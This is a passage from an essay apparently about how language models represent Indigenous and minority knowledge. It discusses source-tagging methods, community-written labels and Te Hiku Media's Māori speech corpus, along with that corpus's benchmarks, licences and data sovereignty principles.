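*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind its answer, so there is no need to search. Each question and answer appears in training both in its ordinary form and with a special marker at the start and a tag for its source dataset at the end. When a developer later puts the marker before a new question, the model gives its answer and then a tag.

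With five datasets, the tag was right 95.9% of the time for a Llama model and 95.7% for a Qwen model. These figures aren't comparable with the Recall@10 scores, because choosing among five tags is far easier than finding one article among thousands. The datasets were also very different, ranging from medical advice to facts about fictional authors. A separate small classifier did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%.

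The test questions were new to the models, so a correct tag shows that a model connected a question with the right dataset, but not which documents produced the answer. In a harder test, each question needed facts from two sources. Across ten attempts, the Llama model named both sources at least once for 99.6% of questions, though the scoring ignored any wrong tags. It answered only about 30% of the questions correctly, so a model can evidently name the right source and still give a wrong answer.

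Mo and colleagues report perfect results on reworded questions, which suggests that their method is less vulnerable to paraphrase than exact matching. But all of those questions concerned the fictional authors, so the same tag was right every time. The method also worked with 199 separate tags, one for each author, but it is unknown whether it could handle millions of overlapping sources. Developers also can't add it to a finished model without further training.

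If it did work at that scale, a reader in the river town could see that the funeral explanation came from guidebooks and that the newsletter gave a different one. This would help, because now the reader sees only one answer, stated confidently, and can't tell whose it is. It wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because even a perfect trace of the funeral story would lead back to the ethnographer's book, and the reader would still have to judge whether the ethnographer had understood the ceremony.

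### Labels written by the community

A label can distinguish insiders' accounts from outsiders' only if it records who wrote them, and that information is usually missing. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) studied whose work a large training corpus contained, but left out the web-scraped parts because no usable information about their authors could be found.

Some writers describe themselves on their websites, and *AboutMe* (2024) used these "About" pages to study whose text survives the filters that developers apply to English training data. The researchers did not try to extract race or gender, because people state these less often there and software could easily get them wrong. Labels inferred from a name or writing style would carry a similar risk.

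It would be safer for communities to write their own labels. *Lessons from Archives* (2019) describes Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities catalogue their material in their own vocabulary and state who may see it. But Mukurtu was built for archives, and nobody appears to have trained a language model on community-written labels and tested whether the labels improved its answers.

Researchers could adapt the design of *MAPLE* for such a test. They would train matched models on the same documents, one with place labels and one with labels the townspeople had written, such as "by a member of the town" or "by a visitor". They would then ask about the boat under each label and count how often the model switched between debts and the funeral. They would also need to ask without any label, as most users would.

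The wording of the labels could matter. Schuster and colleagues found that models favor institutions over individuals when documents conflict, so a model might favor text labeled "the town council" over text labeled "a townsperson". The town would also need a way to stop hotels from labeling their brochures as the work of townspeople.

Labels could also identify groups within a community. Of the ten villagers who write about the cloth tree, six give one family's explanation and four give another's. With one label for all villagers, the ideal predictor assigns the two explanations probabilities of 60% and 40%. With a separate label for each family, it assigns 100% to each family's explanation under that family's label. A system that queried the predictor under both labels could then report that the families disagree and which explanation each one gives.

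## Corpora built and governed by communities

Labels written by insiders help only if the corpus contains insiders' accounts, and a community that passes on most of its knowledge orally may have few written accounts. Some communities are therefore building curated corpora, collections of text or recordings that people choose and check instead of scraping in bulk. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built one from speech and documented the process in detail.

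### Thirty years of radio recordings

Te Hiku Media was founded in 1990 and belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. One of its early programmes featured interviews with elders who were native speakers of Māori. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes how the station archived its recordings and taped important community meetings. In 2013, a meeting with elders led the station towards digital publishing. About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so radio alone could not reach them. The station built its own platform because uploading the recordings to Google or Facebook would have given those companies rights over them.

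The platform now holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some born in the late 19th century, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The article was published by Nvidia, which supplied the station's software and chips. Transcribing this archive by hand was slow, so the station decided to build a speech recogniser. Elders came in to read phrases aloud, and then the station appealed to the public. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech matched with text.

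For later models, staff also transcribed recordings from the archive. One person writes each transcript and a senior language expert reviews it (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, *Fit for our purpose, not yours*). If the audio is unclear, the two discuss the options and agree on the wording. Nine of the 11 people on the data science project were Indigenous (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, 2024).

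The station has used its data to build a transcription service, a synthetic voice and an app that gives feedback on pronunciation (Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation*). Automatic marking of pronunciation is still imprecise. Watson, Allen and colleagues (2023) compared scores from a purpose-built Māori system with those of trained markers, using short formulaic speeches by 304 people, and found only a weak correlation.

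A speech recogniser matters for minority knowledge because it can turn an elder's recorded words into text that a language model could learn from or retrieve.

### How accurate is the recogniser?

The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

Te Hiku Media's error rate on its own benchmark fell from 27% to 10%. Over the same period, its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and its engineers changed the model's design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the careful checking. Lee gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) calls the 92% the best in the world.

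Duncan and colleagues also use the station's benchmark to compare its models with OpenAI's Whisper and a system from Meta. Other published figures for general systems come from a different test, FLEURS. In 2025 the speech company ElevenLabs reported word error rates on its Māori recordings of 15.6% for its own system, 36.5% for Whisper and 42.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These can't be compared directly with Te Hiku Media's 10%, because the two tests contain very different speech:

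| | Te Hiku Media's benchmark | FLEURS, Māori part |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Material | Interviews, broadcasts and community gatherings | Sentences translated from Wikipedia |

Duncan and colleagues found many faults in FLEURS. Its text mentions Māori people only four times, always when discussing their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. The translator used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. Two of the four speakers have poor pronunciation, and in at least one recording the speaker misreads the sentence, so a system that transcribed the spoken words perfectly would get a lower score.

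As Te Hiku Media's model improved on elders' speech, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS contains no such speech. They may be right, but their own benchmark favours their model, since its speakers come from the archive that also supplied training data. A fairer comparison would use recordings of Māori speakers from elsewhere in the country.

### Trials with text models in Māori

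The evidence for text models is much weaker. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, describes trials in which researchers adapted small open models on hardware they could keep on campus. Training a large model from scratch was not feasible. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips costing $25,000 to $30,000 each, at least $400 million in total.

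The researchers had little good text. The Māori part of a widely used, cleaned version of Common Crawl was of poor quality, and much of it wasn't Māori. To adapt Llama 2, they combined Māori theses with machine-translated instructions and machine-translated Wikipedia paragraphs about gods and tribes. When asked who the Māori people of Waikato were, the adapted model answered, in effect, that they were the Māori people of Waikato. When asked about the benefits of school, it kept repeating the word *momo* ("type").

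The report gives sample answers but no test scores from before and after training, so it can't show how much the adaptation changed the model. It is also a poor test of curation, because a good part of the training text was machine-made. The closest measured comparison is the Igbo test by Uzor and colleagues, in which the African-language model AfriqueQwen did much better than the general model Llama 3.3. Because these are two different models, the gap could have other causes.

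Retrieval did not make the Waikato trials succeed either. The researchers supplied an article and asked what a *korowai*, a kind of cloak, is for. The expected answer was that it keeps a person warm and is a sign of prestige, but a small Llama 3.1 model answered "chocolate". One likely reason is that the search program matched passages using software whose vocabulary didn't seem to include Māori. The researchers still think retrieval may be a better investment than further training if someone builds search tools for the language.

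They found that a small classifier could distinguish authentic Māori text from machine translation with about 98% accuracy, although it tended to label short sentences as machine-made. The two kinds of text came from different sources, so the classifier may have learned to recognise subjects or genres as well as bad translation. If it works on other text, it could help corpus curators, including those cleaning up contaminated Wikipedias like the Greenlandic one.

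### Licences, principles and labels

Data sovereignty is a community's authority over how people collect and use data that it produces or that describes it. New Zealand's Māori data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga, holds that free, prior and informed consent should underpin all use of Māori data, and that Māori should decide which data is open and which is restricted (Wintec's *Data sovereignty*).

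Te Hiku Media manages its recordings under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. Māori custom governs their use, and any benefit must go back to the people who were the source of the recordings. Contributors keep ownership while the station acts as guardian, and the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance (The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*). In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Keoni Mahelona, the station's chief technology officer, adds the aim of building Māori technical skills.

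The station doesn't release its data openly. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, so open release would mainly help outsiders. It accepts similar limits on material from others. An archive-sharing agreement announced by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, bars anyone from reusing the recordings in any form the parties haven't agreed to.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles for scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which make data easier to share but don't address who should decide whether to share them. Communities can also attach Traditional Knowledge labels, from the organisation Local Contexts, to their material. They can use these labels to name themselves as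 the source, ask for non-commercial use, or state that people should hear a story only in a certain season.

A language model can't easily follow such a label. If a developer trains a model on a winter story, the model may retell it in July. A retrieval system can comply, because it can check the label each time and withhold the story until winter. Labels and licences also depend on developers' cooperation. The audio collected from the web to train Whisper included 1,381 hours of Māori. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports Indigenous experts' concern that companies harvest such data without consent.

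In October 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published the conclusions of a meeting it had held in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions centre on data commons, in which communities jointly set the conditions for accessing and using their linguistic and cultural data. They also include a call for Indigenous peoples to take part in decisions from the earliest stages of design.

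Practical support is small so far. The GovLab is running a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects. As AIthropology Lab points out, the conclusions are not binding, and one of the conveners is a company with an interest in the data. A commons would strengthen a community's position when a developer asks for permission, but it would give the community no power over developers who don't ask.

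### When outside text swamps a small corpus

In the river town, 80 funeral documents swamp the townspeople's 20. Up-weighting counters this by showing the model some documents more often than others. If training repeats each of the townspeople's documents k times, the ideal predictor gives their explanation a probability of

20k / (20k + 80)

This is 50% when k is 4 and 80% when k is 16.

Developers of multilingual models often up-weight whole languages by making each language's share of training proportional to n^α, where n is the amount of text in that language. Suppose a corpus has 99 English documents for every Māori one. At α = 1, Māori keeps its 1% share. At α = 0.5 the share rises to about 9%, and at α = 0 it is 50%. This method ignores who wrote a text, so it would up-weight outsiders' machine translations into Māori as much as Māori speakers' own writing. With a corpus curated by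 the community, developers can up-weight those documents specifically.

Repeating a small community corpus during training adds no new facts, and it gives more weight to any mistakes in the corpus. Someone also has to decide that the community's own account deserves the extra weight, and a developer who has read only outsiders' accounts has no reason to do so.

A community can train a separate model so that its language does not compete with many others in the training data. Te Hiku Media trained its speech recogniser only on Māori and New Zealand English, whereas Māori made up 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. The recogniser has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion for the large versions of Whisper.

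Swamping can still happen inside a separate model. When the team added 930 hours of English speech and text, the new version began to make mistakes with the northern dialect. Its speakers pronounce *wh* as "h", so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like "hakamua". Earlier versions had spelled the word correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Leoni and colleagues suspect that English words such as "happy" had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter h.

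The overall error rate had improved, so an automatic test alone would have supported releasing this version. The language specialists refused to release it because the model no longer represented the people it was for. The team fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. It added both at once, so it is unclear which one worked.

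Community-built corpora suit speech better than text. A speech recogniser needs to learn sounds and spellings, and a few thousand hours of audio can be enough. A synthetic Māori voice needed less than eight hours of good recordings and reached a word error rate of 6.78%, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). A chatbot has to know far more about the world than one community's archive contains, so a community that wants one would probably have to adapt a general model or connect one to its archive by retrieval.

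### Facts that the corpus leaves out

The bound proved by Kalai and colleagues implies that even a perfectly checked archive would leave a calibrated model guessing about rare facts the archive omits. But curators, unlike a web crawler, can find out what is missing and ask for it.

Suppose a valley has 200 named places, and a team takes a map to the elders and records explanations for 180 of them. If users ask about all the places equally often, the corpus has no answer for 10% of questions. A model that always guesses would get nearly all of these wrong. A retrieval system could check the entry for the place, find no explanation and report that nobody has recorded one.

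Retrieval also helps with the other 180 names, because a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training data. But retrieval works only if the search program can handle the language, as the Waikato trials showed.

### Choosing among members of a community

A curated corpus reflects its curators' choices. Te Hiku Media's most important test uses four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori with little influence from English. The station wants learners to hear that kind of speech. A new version of the model did better on these elders but slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and bilingual conversation, a loss the station considered acceptable. Yet Duncan and colleagues expect younger speakers and learners to use the technology most.

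The benchmark also leans towards the far north, where the station is based, and men supply 10 of its 13 bilingual voices. The bilingual recordings come from community gatherings where men usually do most of the speaking. A Māori-built tool might work less well for someone from another tribe, or for a woman who switches between languages at home, than for a northern elder.

Māori also disagree about how to govern data. The Māori scholar Taiuru has proposed five alternatives to the Kaitiakitanga licence and asks whether the term "Māori data sovereignty" is suitable. Shedlock, interviewed by The Spinoff, considers individual ownership of data a European idea, because many people share the knowledge of a family or tribe. If so, one contributor's consent to record a story may not be enough, because their cousins might prefer to keep it within the family.

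Outsiders also make choices when they collect data, though usually without knowing which groups they favour. Te Hiku Media reports a separate score for each kind of speaker, so its community can see which speakers lost accuracy and can object. The same approach could work for facts. Curators who recorded only the larger family's explanation of the cloth tree would leave the other family's out of the corpus. If they recorded both and named who gave each, a retrieval system could show the disagreement.

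### Knowledge that should stay private

Leoni and colleagues describe knowledge that the station preserves but shares only with the people who should have it, so more coverage isn't always the aim.

But *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* warns that communities which withhold knowledge to protect it from exploitation may also keep it from their own people, so that it is no longer passed on. A young person who lives far from the tribe's land may then have no way to learn it.

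A community that controls its own equipment can make restricted recordings searchable for some people without making them public. Te Hiku Media trains its models on eight Nvidia chips in its own building, so it can transcribe a restricted recording without sending it to another company. It could then let relatives search the transcript while keeping it out of any public model. Keeping it out is important because developers cannot reliably train a model to reveal a fact only to certain people. Once a public model has learned the words of a restricted song, any user might get it to repeat them.

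Access controls can fail as well. Mahelona warns in a 2022 presentation that collaborators' passwords are a possible weak point.

### The case for broad multilingual models

Te Hiku Media had advantages that few communities share: decades of recordings, a language in which about 190,000 people can hold a conversation, and a government award of 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years. Speakers of most of the world's more than 7,000 languages can't expect anything similar soon. A large developer can add many languages at once, and its model can carry over skills from well-documented languages to the others. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project, for example, set out to extend speech technology from about a hundred languages to more than a thousand.

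General systems can already be useful in Māori. From sample transcripts of a few recordings, the Waikato researchers found that Whisper transcribed Māori so well without adaptation that they didn't try to improve it. It also coped with English sentences in a Māori television programme. Meta's system did reasonably well on short clips but produced garbled text from the same programme. Erdocia and Walsh (2026) see similarly mixed results in work on disinformation. Large models perform worst in languages with little text, but they can also transfer tools for detecting false content to languages that have no such tools.

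For a speaker whose language has no tools, imperfect transcription this year may be more useful than excellent transcription in ten years. This is a strong argument for broad training, particularly for everyday tasks such as captioning. Communities may also want to be included. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker for the Sámi Parliament, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, asked that Norway's national language models reflect Sámi realities.

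Large developers aren't always first, though. Te Hiku Media already had a working Māori speech recogniser when OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. Quality also tends to lag behind English, as the First Peoples' Cultural Council and its partners warned. Mahelona discussed the problems that arise when large technology companies bring "solutions" to Indigenous languages in *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), a September interview for the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

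The two approaches can also be combined. For Microsoft's *Paza*, researchers further trained existing speech models on public and curated recordings in six Kenyan languages. Their benchmark also identifies languages in which such local models beat general ones. A community could likewise further train an openly released model on its own computers, without handing over its archive.

Speed and reach matter most when the aim is for a model to handle a language. They help less with a community's knowledge of itself, because skills transfer between languages more readily than local facts do, as Takase and Honda's results for Japanese suggest. A broad model that learned the river town's language from translated guidebooks could soon use it well, but its answers in that language would still wrongly describe the town's ceremony as a funeral.
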